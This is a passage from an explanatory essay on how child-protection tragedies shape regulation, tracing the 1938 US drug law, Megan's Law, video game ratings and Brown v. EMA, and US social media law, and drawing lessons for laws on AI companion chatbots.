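# How child-protection incidents shape the trajectory of AI regulation

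## How a tragedy becomes a law, and how to judge the result

A child-protection incident is an event in which a product, service or person harms a child and the public learns of it. The two kinds that have mattered most in AI politics since 2025 are the deaths of teenagers after long conversations with chatbots and the use of AI tools to make sexualised images of children. Lawmakers have passed more AI legislation in response to these incidents than to almost any other concern. Much of it covers companion chatbots, which hold human-like conversations and can sustain a relationship with a user over many sessions, though each law defines them differently. One measure, California's Adam's Law, is named after a teenager who died.

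The value of such laws is uncertain. A child's death can prompt a legislature to act after it has ignored experts for years, and a rule written for one kind of chatbot may later be extended to AI generally. But the rule may also stay limited to the kind of harm that prompted it, and do nothing about harms that have no identifiable victim.

The pattern is much older than AI. Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin begin *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) by saying that scholars commonly believe new regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals. Their examples include Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, which made it easier to pass the 1906 food and drug law, and the gas leak at Bhopal. This "tragedy narrative" competes with capture theory, the view that industries tend to get the regulation that suits them. Carpenter and Sin studied the American drug law of 1938, which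 is a good case to start with because a man who helped draft the original bill wrote down what happened to it.

### The elixir and the drug bill

In September 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began shipping a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chief chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and no law required it to check anything else. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), published in the magazine of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recounts the case.

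Counts of the dead vary. *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* (Cavers), written within months of the law's passage, reports at least 73 deaths and perhaps over 90. Later histories put the total slightly above 100. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* gives 105, of whom 71 were adults and 34, about a third, were children. *Drugs that will take little lives* (Gaw, 2015) nonetheless describes the victims as mostly children, an impression that probably owes something to the publicity around one child's death. Maisie Nidiffer wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt about the death of her six-year-old daughter Joan and enclosed a photograph. Newspapers across the country printed Joan's picture. When both houses of Congress asked for a report on the deaths, the Secretary of Agriculture, whose department then housed the FDA, included the letter and the photograph.

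Congress was already considering a bill to replace the 1906 Act. Senator Royal Copeland of New York had introduced it on 12 June 1933, and committees had removed parts of it over the following four years. Makers of patent medicines opposed it, as did apple growers, who disliked federal limits on the lead arsenate left on fruit. Newspapers feared losing advertising revenue. Cavers counted one front-page story about the bill in the *New York Times* in five years, and it reported a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

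The deaths exposed a gap in the 1906 Act that few people outside the FDA had noticed. The Act did not prohibit harmful drugs, so a lethal medicine was legal if it met its own stated standard and carried no false label. The FDA recovered 234 of the 240 gallons that Massengill had made, and its only legal ground was the product's name. An "elixir" is by definition an alcoholic solution, and this one contained no alcohol. Ballentine points out that the agency would have had no case if the company had called it a "solution".

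The reformers' own bill had nearly the same gap. Cavers conceded that the disaster could quite possibly have happened even if Congress had enacted any of the earlier drafts, which would have let officials seize a dangerous drug once it was on the market but not keep it off. The 1933 drafting group had kept the existing approach of policing drugs after they went on sale, and Cavers later thought that a general licensing system could never have passed. After the deaths, a limited licensing system passed almost without resistance. Copeland introduced a short bill that barred from interstate commerce any drug not generally recognised as safe, unless the maker held an official finding on its safety. The Senate approved it without debate in May 1938. A fuller text by Representative Virgil Chapman went into the main bill, which Roosevelt signed on 25 June.

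Under the new section, the maker of a new drug had to file an application with the drug's composition, manufacturing methods, samples, proposed labels and reports of safety investigations. Officials could refuse the application if the tests were inadequate, showed the drug to be unsafe or failed to show that it was safe. If officials did nothing, the application took effect after 60 days, though they could extend the period to 180. Before 1938 the government had to find a fault in a product already on sale, but the new law required the company to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995), a medical history of the episode, describes the FDA's change from a policing agency into one that evaluates new drugs.

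Ballentine gives the usual account, that the deaths hastened the passage of a stalled bill. Cavers, who was closer to the events and admitted his bias as a participant, made a narrower claim. He thought some new law had been likely all along, and held the tragedy directly responsible for one added provision. The rest of the story supports him, because the ordinary lobbying continued over clauses that had nothing to do with the elixir. In March 1938, about five months after the deaths, Congress settled that the Federal Trade Commission, the agency for unfair business practices, would control drug advertising, with penalties Cavers considered feeble. He counted this as the reformers' main defeat. The last big fight, in June, was over the apple growers' demand for wider powers to challenge regulations in court.

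### Why some deaths change the law

The same sequence recurs in many later cases. A child is harmed in a way that anyone can picture. Reporters find the family, and the parents make the harm personal, by letter in 1937 and now more often by testifying before a committee. A legislator who already has a bill uses the case to support it or rewrites the bill around the case. Opponents who could once let the bill die quietly must now oppose it in front of the parents, and many prefer to bargain over details. The vote that follows is often lopsided.

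John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three largely separate streams: problems that people worry about, solutions that specialists have worked out, and the political mood. Occasionally they meet and a "policy window" opens, usually too briefly for anyone to draft a new solution. On this view, the content of a law depends heavily on which solutions were ready beforehand. For AI, that suggests chatbot laws will resemble earlier social media bills, with their age checks, parental controls and warnings, whether or not chatbots harm children in the way social media feeds do.

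Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) studies focusing events, which are sudden, visible harms that move a problem up the political agenda. It compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and finds that the size of the harm did not determine what followed. Earthquakes had an organised community of scientists and engineers who knew what they wanted from Congress and used each new quake to ask for it. Hurricanes had no such community, and the aftermath was mostly about relief money. Applied to AI, this pattern favours harms that have bereaved parents and established child-safety groups to press for action over harms that are slow or scattered. It also makes frontier-model laws, which regulate the developers of the most capable AI models and aim mainly at catastrophic risks, harder to pass, because their supporters are organised but have to argue from events that have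 not happened.

The economist Anthony Downs described what comes after the vote in a 1972 essay on the "issue-attention cycle". The cycle begins with a problem that experts know about and the public does not. An event then alarms people, who are at first confident that something can be done. Once they learn how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up, they lose interest for a long time, with occasional revivals. Downs also noted, though summaries often omit it, that the agencies and programmes created during the enthusiastic phase tend to outlast it. This suggests that AI laws will pass quickly after a death and face their court challenges and budget rounds when few people are watching. A law that sets up an office, or a standing duty to file something with one, should hold up better than a law whose enforcement depends on continued public anger.

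### The sceptical account

Those three theories are neutral on whether the alarm is justified, but scholars in another tradition start from the suspicion that it often is not. Stanley Cohen's *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972) examined the reaction to scuffles between two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers, in English seaside towns in 1964. Newspapers portrayed modest damage as a national menace, and the police and magistrates responded to that exaggerated portrayal. Cohen used "moral panic" to mean a reaction out of proportion to the threat, directed at a group or thing that people have come to see as an enemy of society's values.

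New technology attracts such reactions, especially when it affects young people. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* collects examples going back to Socrates, who thought that writing would ruin learners' memories. The complaints are mostly about new technologies and seldom about those that have existed for generations, such as the printing press. Legislators can react this way too. *Socio-technical context for insertable devices*, a study of microchips that people choose to have under their skin, mentions a Nevada lawmaker, Skip Daly, who proposed banning all such implants, including voluntary ones, because of unfounded fears about tracking.

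In 2020, the psychologist Amy Orben described this more exactly as the Sisyphean cycle of technology panics. A new technology spreads among children and adults worry. Politicians turn to scientists for answers, but the scientists have no settled theory of how technology affects children, so they start from scratch, as their predecessors did with radio and television. Good evidence takes years, and before it arrives, another technology appears and the work starts over. Orben partly blamed her own discipline. In a passage that *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* reproduces, she wrote that there is "little impetus for the field to reflect about its own methodology", and asked whether psychologists who contribute to the cycle bring any net benefit.

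If Cohen's model fits AI, the new laws will go too far. They will treat chatbots as the enemy, favor bans, and do more to express disapproval than to prevent injury. If Orben's model fits, legislatures will act before there is much evidence, and the first solid studies of teenagers and chatbots will appear after legislators have moved on to another technology. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* makes a version of this argument, citing earlier "privacy panic cycles" over portable cameras, drones and wearable devices and suggesting that some present concerns about AI may fade in the same way. It also says that blackmail with faked images is an old wrong that raises no new ethical puzzle. That may be so, but a legislature has good reason to pass a statute when an old wrong becomes easier to commit.

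The panic account has a deeper problem, because calling a reaction disproportionate requires knowing the size of the harm, which is usually what people are disputing during a controversy. The elixir case looked like a panic, with a grieving mother and a photograph in the papers, but the product was poisonous. An American Medical Association laboratory settled the matter by identifying the toxic ingredient soon after the first reports, and animal experiments confirmed it. No comparable test exists for whether a conversation caused harm. A teenager who dies after months of talking to a chatbot may also have been ill, isolated or in trouble for other reasons, and even a dozen such cases cannot separate these causes. Sceptics and campaigners are therefore both arguing with less evidence than they would like, so it makes sense to judge the laws by what becomes of them as well as by the mood in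 which they passed.

### Three tests, and a law that passes only some of them

Readers can judge a rule that a tragedy prompted by its breadth, durability and effect. Breadth is how far the rule reaches beyond the facts of the incident. Durability is whether it survives in court, whether anyone enforces it, and whether lawmakers keep or strengthen it once attention fades. Effect is whether it measurably reduces the harm it targets.

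The 1938 drug law does well on breadth because it covered every new drug, when Congress could have just banned one solvent or required liquid medicines to list their ingredients. It also does well on durability, since Congress kept the system and added to it in 1962. The best-known evidence of its effect is a single episode. The FDA kept thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in Europe, off the American market, and Ballentine credits the new-drug section for that. Frances Kelsey, the official responsible, had worked on the animal experiments with the elixir as a graduate student. The story is persuasive, but it comes from the agency's own magazine and doesn't measure the law's effect. The 1962 amendments were also a pending bill that passed after a drug disaster, so Congress improved even a sound system only after another tragedy.

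Few laws spread, survive and work. A ban on a single ingredient can last for a century without covering the next poison, and a judge can block a statute that covers every website in a state before it takes effect. Legislators should worry most about laws that spread and survive but don't work, and the leading candidate is Megan's Law.

In July 1994 a man who had served a prison sentence for a sex offence murdered seven-year-old Megan Kanka in Hamilton, New Jersey. By the end of October the state had a law requiring people convicted of sex offences to register their addresses and the authorities to warn the community about those they judged most dangerous. As in 1938, a death also changed a bill that was already before Congress. The Wetterling Act, also named after a child, required states to keep registries, and according to Zgoba and Mitchell (2021), in *The effectiveness of Sex Offender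 Registration and Notification*, Megan's murder led to the addition of community notification. All fifty states adopted some version of these measures within about a decade. Later laws added satellite tracking, controls on internet use and limits on where registered people could live, and by 2021 the registries listed more than 935,000 people.

Zgoba, Witt and colleagues (*Megan's Law*, 2008) tested the original law in New Jersey. They drew a random sample of 550 men whom the state had released from prison between 1990 and 2000 after sex offences, fifty for each year, half of them from a specialised treatment prison. They followed each man for 2,358 days, or about six and a half years, and compared those released before the law took effect with those released after. Police re-arrested 10.0 per cent of the earlier group for a new sex crime and 7.6 per cent of the later group, a difference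 that chance could easily explain. The law had no detectable effect on how soon men were re-arrested or on the type of offence. Re-arrests for crimes of any kind fell from 49.7 to 41.2 per cent, but that decline had begun before the law. The 15 counties that answered a cost survey were spending close to $4 million a year on the system by 2007.

This null result needs care because the sample included only about fifty re-arrests for sex crimes. The rate would have had to drop by roughly half for an ordinary significance test to detect the change. Arrests also miss the many offences that victims never report. Later work strengthens the finding, however. In *Megan's Law 20 Years Later*, Zgoba, Jennings and Salerno (2018) followed 547 New Jersey offenders for an average of 15 years and again found no difference in reoffending rates. Zgoba and Mitchell then pooled 18 studies covering 474,640 people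 and found no significant effect on reoffending, whether they counted arrests or convictions, though they included studies regardless of how rigorous the designs were.

Flattery and Noel (2020), however, reviewed the research for the federal government in *Sex Offender Registration and Notification Policies* and called it indeterminate. Zgoba and Mitchell describe a large analysis by J. J. Prescott and Jonah Rockoff, which covered more than 300,000 sex offences in 15 states and found that registration with the police reduced crimes against victims whom the offender knew. It did not find the same reduction in crimes against strangers, although a stranger's crime is supposed to justify warning the public.

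The New Jersey data suggest why the notices achieved so little. The law was designed to warn families about a dangerous man next door whom they did not know about. In the sample, strangers accounted for 16 per cent of cases and family members for 48 per cent, and 77 per cent of the crimes took place in the victim's or the offender's own home. Legislators extended the rule to hundreds of thousands of people but still designed it around the same kind of crime. Applying a law to more people does not mean it can stop more kinds of harm, and the same may prove true of chatbot laws that bind a whole industry to prevent one sort of conversation. Weak results have done little to shrink the registries, and few politicians would probably volunteer to repeal a statute named after a murdered child.

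### The legal terms

How well AI laws do on these tests depends on a few legal ideas. The broadest is a duty of care, which requires companies to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm without prescribing each step. It can cover products that nobody had thought of when the law passed, but it leaves companies unsure what will satisfy it. Most rules for children also depend on age assurance, which means any method of establishing whether a user is a child, from self-declaration to identity checks. Weak methods are easy to cheat, while strong ones require adults to prove their age too, which reduces their privacy. This loss of privacy comes up in nearly every lawsuit on the subject.

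It also matters who can enforce the rule. A private right of action lets harmed people sue instead of leaving enforcement to officials. Companies usually fight it harder than anything else in a bill, because people can sue even when officials lack the time or budget to do so. In the United States, a service may answer such a suit by invoking Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others. Congress wrote it with users' posts in mind, and it is hard to apply to a chatbot that composes its own replies. A federal law can also displace a state's rule on the same subject, which is called preemption, even if no court has found fault with the rule.

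Constitutional challenges have stopped the most ambitious American laws for children. Strict scrutiny is the hardest US constitutional test for a law that restricts speech because of its content. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, and few laws survive. The more speech a law restricts, the harder it is to defend as narrowly tailored. The test also requires the kind of proof of harm that, if Orben is right, science is slowest to produce. A legislature can pass a law because of a mother's testimony, but the state's lawyers will need studies to defend it in court.

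## Video games, from Senate hearings to a Supreme Court defeat

American politicians spent almost twenty years trying to protect children from video games, an earlier interactive medium. In 1993 senators began pressing video game companies to rate their products by age. The companies did so, and games still carry the ratings on their boxes. Several states later banned the sale of violent games to minors, but federal courts struck the bans down.

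### The hearings and the bill that never passed

*Mortal Kombat*, a fighting game that used digitised images of real actors, reached home consoles in September 1993. Players of the Sega version could finish an opponent by ripping out his heart or pulling off his head. Nintendo had insisted on a version without the blood. A senior aide to Senator Joseph Lieberman of Connecticut saw the game because his son had asked for it, and he raised it with the senator. Lieberman also objected to *Night Trap*, which used filmed actors and showed hooded attackers stalking young women in a house.

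Lieberman and Senator Herb Kohl of Wisconsin held a joint hearing on 9 December. According to the edited transcript in *The Ratings Game, Part 2* (2021), Lieberman opened with two crimes then in the news, the abduction and killing of a young girl and a mass shooting on a commuter train. He did not suggest that a game had played any part in either. The elixir of 1937 had demonstrably killed people, but the senators had no victim of a video game, so they relied on the urgency of violent crime, which was close to its peak that year.

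The hearing's factual basis was weak in other ways. Senator Byron Dorgan said *Night Trap* was about trapping and killing women, when the player's task is to protect them. Parker Page, who ran an advocacy group on children's television and wanted limits on game violence, conceded that researchers had published only a handful of studies, and that the experiments used crude games from the early 1980s. The hearing still had quick results. Within days, Toys R Us removed *Night Trap* from all 581 of its US stores, The Independent reported.

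Much of the industry had announced that morning that it would create a rating system, which Lieberman called the least it could do. In February 1994 he introduced the *Video Game Rating Act of 1994* in the Senate to make sure the industry followed through. The bill would have created a temporary commission of five presidential appointees to spend a year working with the companies on voluntary standards. After that year, the commission could have required makers and sellers to give buyers adequate information about violence and sex in games, but it could not have banned anything. If the voluntary system proved good enough, the commission would have shut itself down. The bill also exempted the companies' talks about ratings from antitrust law, which otherwise makes competitors wary of agreeing on how to sell their products.

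Some in the industry wanted to dare the senators to pass a law, since it would have been open to constitutional challenge. *The Ratings Game, Part 3* describes people shouting about censorship at a trade-show meeting that January. Jack Heistand, an executive at the publisher Electronic Arts, instead gathered the console makers privately. Nobody could release a game for a console without its maker's licence, so a handful of companies could impose ratings on every publisher of console games. They founded a trade association in April and, under it, the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB).

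At a hearing on 29 July, Lieberman said he and Kohl would drop their proposals once the ratings were in use, and a Wal-Mart manager promised to promote them, according to Supermarket News' *Rating System Gets 2 Senators' Votes*. The ESRB opened on 16 September. Makers of computer games, which needed no licence, set up a rival scheme in which publishers answered a questionnaire about their own products, as the Roanoke Times' *Video-Game Ratings Unveiled* (1994) reported. The ESRB won out, partly because Sony required its ratings for the new PlayStation. In *Part 4* of a history the ESRB commissioned, Harris (2020) quotes a Nintendo executive who recalled no formal end to the threat from Washington and said it just "ebbed away".

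### How the ratings work

*Testimony of ESRB President Patricia Vance* (Vance, 2006), given to a Senate subcommittee, describes how the board rates games. Before release, a publisher fills in a detailed questionnaire and sends a video of all the relevant content, including the most extreme scenes. At least three trained raters with no ties to the industry watch the video, and each recommends an age category. M, for Mature, means 17 and over, and AO, for Adults Only, means 18 and over. The board issues a rating once a majority agrees, and the publisher can accept it, appeal, or change the game and resubmit it. Staff later check finished games, and the board can fine a publisher up to $1 million for the worst failures to disclose content.

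None of this binds retailers, and Vance acknowledged that the board cannot stop a cashier from selling an M-rated game to a twelve-year-old. Most large retailers nonetheless refused to stock unrated games, and many adopted age checks. They did so because chains that sell toys and groceries to families don't want to be in the news for selling gory games to children, and because each state bill threatened them with fines.

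The system faced its hardest test in 2005, when players found an explicit sex scene in the code of *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*, then one of the best-selling games in the country, that could be unlocked with an unofficial download. The Sun Journal (2005) reported that the board changed the rating from M to AO and that Wal-Mart, Target, Best Buy and Circuit City pulled the game. Vance presented this as proof of strong enforcement, and the penalty did hurt the publisher. But the raters had missed the scene because the publisher had not disclosed it, and she admitted that no rating system could have found it before release.

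### Columbine and the state bans

In April 1999 two students murdered twelve schoolmates and a teacher at Columbine High School in Colorado. Both had played violent games, and longtime critics of such games could now point to the killings. On 1 June President Clinton asked for a federal study of how companies marketed violent entertainment to children, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC Goes Undercover to Study Ratings Enforcement by Entertainment Industry* (2013). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported in September 2000, and the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing the following week on what the Constitution would let Congress do about such marketing. Lieberman then proposed a bill to fine companies up to $11,000 for marketing adult-rated media to minors, according to the Women's Congressional Policy Institute's account of another hearing. Congress did not pass the bill.

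States and cities went further than Congress. They banned selling or renting violent games to minors, or letting minors play them in arcades, and the industry sued each time. Federal appeals courts ruled against Indianapolis in 2001 and St. Louis County in 2003. Illinois lost in a trial court in 2005, and Michigan, Minnesota and Louisiana lost in 2006. Legislators could read these rulings before they voted, but passing a ban still carried little political risk, because parents worried about games would remember the vote and probably wouldn't remember that a court had blocked the law.

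California passed its version in 2005. The law banned selling or renting a "violent video game" to anyone under 18, required an "18" label on the box and set a civil fine of up to $1,000. It covered games in which players could kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault an image of a human being, and that also met three conditions borrowed from obscenity law. The game had to appeal, in a reasonable person's judgment, to a "deviant or morbid interest" of minors, offend community standards of what is suitable for them, and lack serious value for them. Parents, grandparents, aunts, uncles and guardians could still buy such games for a child.

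### *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*

The case reached the Supreme Court after California had lost twice in the lower courts. On 27 June 2011, in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the justices ruled against the state by seven votes to two, though only five joined the main opinion. Justice Antonin Scalia began that opinion with a point California had conceded, that games are speech. Like books and films, they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot. The player's ability to affect the story does not change that, as readers of choose-your-own-adventure books had been able to do the same since 1969.

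California's strongest precedent was *Ginsberg v. New York*, a 1968 decision that let states stop shops from selling sexual material to minors even when adults could lawfully buy it. Scalia replied that obscenity had always been outside the First Amendment, and New York had only adjusted its definition for younger readers. Depictions of violence had never been excluded from protection. Children's stories are full of them, he noted, citing the queen in *Snow White*, who dances to her death in red-hot slippers. A legislature could not create a new category of unprotected speech just because it thought the speech did more harm than good. The law therefore restricted protected speech because of its content, and had to pass strict scrutiny.

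California's law failed first on the evidence. The state admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors, and asked the Court to defer to the legislature's prediction that one existed. Scalia refused, because under strict scrutiny the state bears the risk of uncertainty. The studies, mostly by the psychologist Craig Anderson and a few colleagues, showed at best a correlation between violent games and very small effects. In one study, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". Anderson had also testified that the effects were about as large as those of television violence, and that researchers had found the same effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons and even from a picture of a gun.

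That testimony weakened the case for the law in a second way. If cartoons had the same effect, a law that restricted only games covered too little to show that the state was serious about the harm. The exception for relatives made this worse, since a child could have a supposedly dangerous game if an uncle approved. The law also covered too much, because it applied to children whose parents had no objection. Parents who did object could already use the ESRB's ratings, and the FTC had found that shops enforced these better than the ratings for films or music.

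Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, agreed only that the law should be struck down. He thought its definition was too vague to give shops fair notice, and he would not have decided whether a better-drafted law could stand. He also thought the majority was too sure that a new technology was like the old ones. Reading about Raskolnikov killing the pawnbroker in *Crime and Punishment*, he argued, is not the same experience as choosing to swing the axe in a game and seeing the result in high definition. He warned that the ruling might require proof that nobody could realistically obtain. He added that the industry had adopted its ratings under threat of federal regulation, and that the Court might now have largely removed that threat.

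Justice Clarence Thomas dissented on historical grounds, arguing that the founding generation gave parents such complete authority over children that "the freedom of speech" never included a right to speak to minors without going through their parents. No other justice joined his dissent. Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent was closer to the arguments legislators make now. He applied strict scrutiny and thought the law passed it, because it only stopped children from buying, without an adult, extremely violent games that the industry itself considered unsuitable for them. He cited laboratory experiments, studies that followed children over time, and statements by medical associations, and would have deferred to the legislature where experts disagreed. He also asked why a state could stop a 13-year-old boy from buying a picture of a nude woman but not a game in which he tortures and kills a woman.

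Breyer was right that the research included more than correlations, and the majority understated it when they joked about "explode". But feeling or acting more aggressively in a laboratory is very different from hurting someone. The American Psychological Association, whose 2005 resolution Breyer quoted, still reports a link between violent games and aggressive behaviour, though it considers the evidence insufficient to link the games to criminal violence.

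### What the undercover shoppers found

The Court's confidence in the ratings rested on unusual data. From 2000, the FTC repeatedly sent unaccompanied teenagers aged 13 to 16 into shops to try to buy M-rated games. The figures for the first two rounds come from GameSpot's *FTC: M-rated Sales to Minors Down*, and those for 2008 come from Game Developer's *FTC Survey Shows Kids Unable To Buy Mature Games*. All the other figures come from the FTC itself.

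| Survey | Teenagers able to buy an M-rated game |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 85% |
| 2001 | 78% |
| 2003 | 69% |
| 2005–06 | 42% |
| 2008 | 20% |
| 2009 | 20% |
| 2010 | 13% |
| 2012 | 13% |

The first result came six years after the ratings began, so labels alone had evidently done little to stop shops selling to minors. The Entertainment Merchants Association's *FTC Survey* says the result unpleasantly surprised the trade. Sales to minors then fell as the FTC kept testing, the big chains tightened their policies and the states passed their bans. In the 2005–06 round, teenagers' attempts to buy succeeded 35 per cent of the time at national chains and 63 per cent at regional or local shops. The FTC (2009) reported to Congress that many of the large chains later submitted to regular audits by undercover shoppers through the ESRB's retail council.

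These numbers cannot separate the effect of the ratings from that of the threatened fines, but one comparison suggests that the threat mattered. In 2012 the FTC found that Target refused to sell an M-rated game on all 37 attempts, yet sold R-rated films on DVD to 51 per cent of the teenagers who tried to buy them. Both ratings are meant to keep unaccompanied buyers under 17 away. If Target had been acting only out of general caution about children, it would have refused both, so something specific to games was at work, and games were the product that states kept trying to ban. Alito and Breyer had both warned that enforcement might slip once the threat of regulation was gone, but it had not slipped by the time of the 2012 survey, about a year after *Brown*.

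The surveys measured only sales over a shop counter. Vance cited an FTC finding that adults were involved in 83 per cent of game purchases, so children probably got most of the games they played without a cashier having to decide whether to sell to them. The surveys also did not measure aggression. American violent crime began a long fall in 1994, before most games carried a rating, so the ESRB's ratings can hardly explain it.

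### What the ratings left out

Critics of self-regulation also complain that the ratings describe what appears on the screen but not how a game keeps children playing and paying. The board's categories in 2006 were violence, sex, language, drugs and gambling. By the late 2010s many games were free to download and made money from purchases during play, including "loot boxes", which are paid prizes with random contents. David Zendle and Paul Cairns surveyed more than 7,000 players in 2018 and found that those who spent more on loot boxes had more severe gambling problems, although the survey could not show which caused which.

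The ESRB responded with a label for in-game purchases in 2018 and a further notice about random items in 2020. But these labels don't limit what a game may do, and publishers have not applied them reliably. Leon Xiao reported in 2023 that about seven in ten popular games with loot boxes on Google's app store did not display the random-items notice. The largest correction came from the FTC, using general consumer and privacy law. In December 2022 Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, agreed to pay $520 million to settle FTC charges that it had collected children's data unlawfully and used confusing button layouts to trigger unwanted purchases.

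The ratings were broader than the bans. They covered nearly every game sold in American shops, and they addressed sexual content and drugs as well as the violence that had upset the senators, though they only addressed content. The bans applied to one kind of content in one medium, and that narrowness helped to defeat them in court. The two differed even more in durability, since the ratings have lasted more than thirty years and courts struck down every one of those bans. There is good evidence that fewer minors bought M-rated games on their own, but no good evidence that this prevented any violence. The bans may deserve some of the credit for the drop in purchases, because they frightened retailers even while they were losing in court.

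### What carries over to chatbots

If courts treat a chatbot's output as speech, a law that keeps minors away from chatbots because of that output will have to meet the standard in *Brown*. The state would need evidence that chatbots cause harm, and would have to explain why it had singled them out. Whether the output counts as speech is unresolved in the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths. The politics of 1994, when a credible threat of regulation got rival game companies to cooperate within months, may also repeat themselves. Apple and Google, which control the main app stores, could require chatbot makers to meet safety standards, much as Sony required ratings for games.

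Game ratings would be hard to copy for chatbots. A game's content is mostly fixed when it ships, so a publisher can submit a video of the most extreme material for three people to review. A chatbot generates its replies during use, and its worst conversation may come in the fourth month of one teenager's use, after the company has updated the model twice. Testers can sample its behaviour and repeat the tests after each update, but this gives them only an estimate of risk. The hidden scene in *San Andreas* embarrassed the ESRB because it was unusual for a game to contain material the raters hadn't seen, but nearly everything a chatbot will say is unknown at release.

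The shops' refusals also depended on a cashier who could look at a 14-year-old and ask for identification. No cashier sees the person who opens a chatbot in a web browser, so the company has to rely on some other form of age assurance. Games have had the same problem since they moved from boxes to downloads, and the undercover surveys of physical shops don't measure how well online stores manage it.

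The alleged harm also differs. Critics argued that games made children in general slightly more aggressive, and that some of those children might then hurt other people. The chatbot cases concern particular teenagers who died, often leaving a written record of the chatbot's messages to them. That record does not settle what caused a death, but a jury can use it to decide whether a company acted carelessly towards one child, a question no study of violent games could have answered.

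## Social media in the United States, from blocked statutes to court-ordered changes

Social media companies raised much the same constitutional objections as the game makers, and for most of three decades courts blocked laws restricting them. The main federal law on children's use of the internet dates from 1998 and covers only the personal data of children under 13. In 2026 juries began to find against the companies, and in August Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to limit how long teenagers can use its apps. The states won that agreement by suing over how Meta built its products and what it told the public about them, rather than over what users had posted.

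### How Section 230 outlived the law around it

In June 1995 Senator James Exon of Nebraska brought to the Senate a binder of pornographic pictures from the internet and invited colleagues to look through it. A few weeks later *Time* ran a cover story on "cyberporn", based on a student's study that other researchers soon discredited. Congress passed Exon's Communications Decency Act in February 1996 as part of a larger telecommunications law. Anyone who knowingly sent "indecent" material to a minor online, or displayed "patently offensive" material where a minor could see it, faced up to two years in prison.

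The Supreme Court struck down those provisions in *Reno v. ACLU* in June 1997. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that, to protect children, they suppressed a great deal of speech that adults had a right to exchange. The terms were loose enough to cover a discussion of safe sex, and ordinary website operators had no affordable way to check a visitor's age. Parents could install filtering software, which would restrict less speech. The Court also gave the internet stronger protection than broadcasting gets, so later laws restricting online content to protect children would usually face strict scrutiny. Congress passed a narrower law on commercial pornography in 1998, but courts kept it from ever taking effect.

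The 1996 Act also contained Section 230. Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden had written it as an alternative to Exon's approach, after a New York court ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's libel because it moderated its message boards. They wanted companies to be able to remove offensive posts without becoming responsible for the ones they missed. Nobody challenged Section 230 in *Reno*, so companies kept its protection while escaping the criminal penalties. In November 1997 a federal appeals court read Section 230 broadly in *Zeran v. America Online*, barring a suit even though the plaintiff had told the company about the false posts. Other courts followed, usually dismissing such cases before discovery, the stage at which a plaintiff can demand the other side's internal documents.

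### COPPA, the law that lasted

Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) in October 1998, four months after the FTC reported that 89 per cent of the children's websites it had surveyed collected personal information. The law did not follow a tragedy. Operators of sites aimed at children under 13, and operators who actually know that a user is under 13, must tell parents what data they collect and get verifiable parental consent before collecting it. The FTC and state attorneys general enforce the law, and individuals cannot sue under it.

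COPPA has lasted partly because it regulates what companies do with data, not what anyone may say or read, so companies have a weak First Amendment case against it. It also lets the FTC update the rules without a new statute. In 2013 the agency extended them to photographs, location data and the identifiers that advertisers use to track people. A revision the agency finished in January 2025 requires separate parental consent before a company shares a child's data with most third parties, forbids keeping the data indefinitely and covers biometric identifiers such as faceprints. Companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of it. This history fits Downs's observation that agencies outlast the public alarm.

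Companies also found the law easy to comply with. Most social networks banned under-13s in their terms of service and avoided learning who was breaking the ban. In a 2011 survey by danah boyd and colleagues, 55 per cent of parents of 12-year-olds said their child had a Facebook account, and most of those parents had helped create it. The law did not protect teenagers aged 13 and over. Edward Markey, who sponsored the measure in the House, has said he wanted the cut-off at 16 but had to accept a lower age. Because COPPA regulates data, a company with a parent's consent could design its feed however it liked.

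Breaking the law can still be expensive. *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (Bond, 2026) reports that TikTok agreed in August 2026 to pay $400 million to settle the Justice Department's claims that it had illegally collected children's data.

### A stalled bill and a blocked code

A leak of internal Facebook research revived Congress's interest. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing the research, which a former employee, Frances Haugen, had copied. According to one slide, Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems.

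Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) five months later. It would have given platforms a duty of care towards minors in the design of their features, covering listed harms such as eating disorders, sexual exploitation and compulsive use. Civil-liberties groups objected that officials could use the duty to make platforms hide lawful material, especially about gender and sexuality. The sponsors responded by taking enforcement of the duty away from state attorneys general and leaving it to the FTC. The Senate passed the bill by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but House leaders, citing free speech, never brought it to a vote. A House version in December 2025 dropped the duty of care, and in 2026 KOSA became a bargaining chip in the fight over state AI laws. Bond reports that after the Meta settlement, KOSA's sponsors were again urging Congress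 to pass it before the end of the year.

California moved faster, passing its Age-Appropriate Design Code without a dissenting vote in 2022. The law copied a British code and applied to any online service that children were likely to use. Before launching a feature, a company had to assess in writing whether its design could expose children to harmful content or contacts, and make a plan to reduce the risk. It also had to estimate users' ages or give everyone the privacy settings suited to a child.

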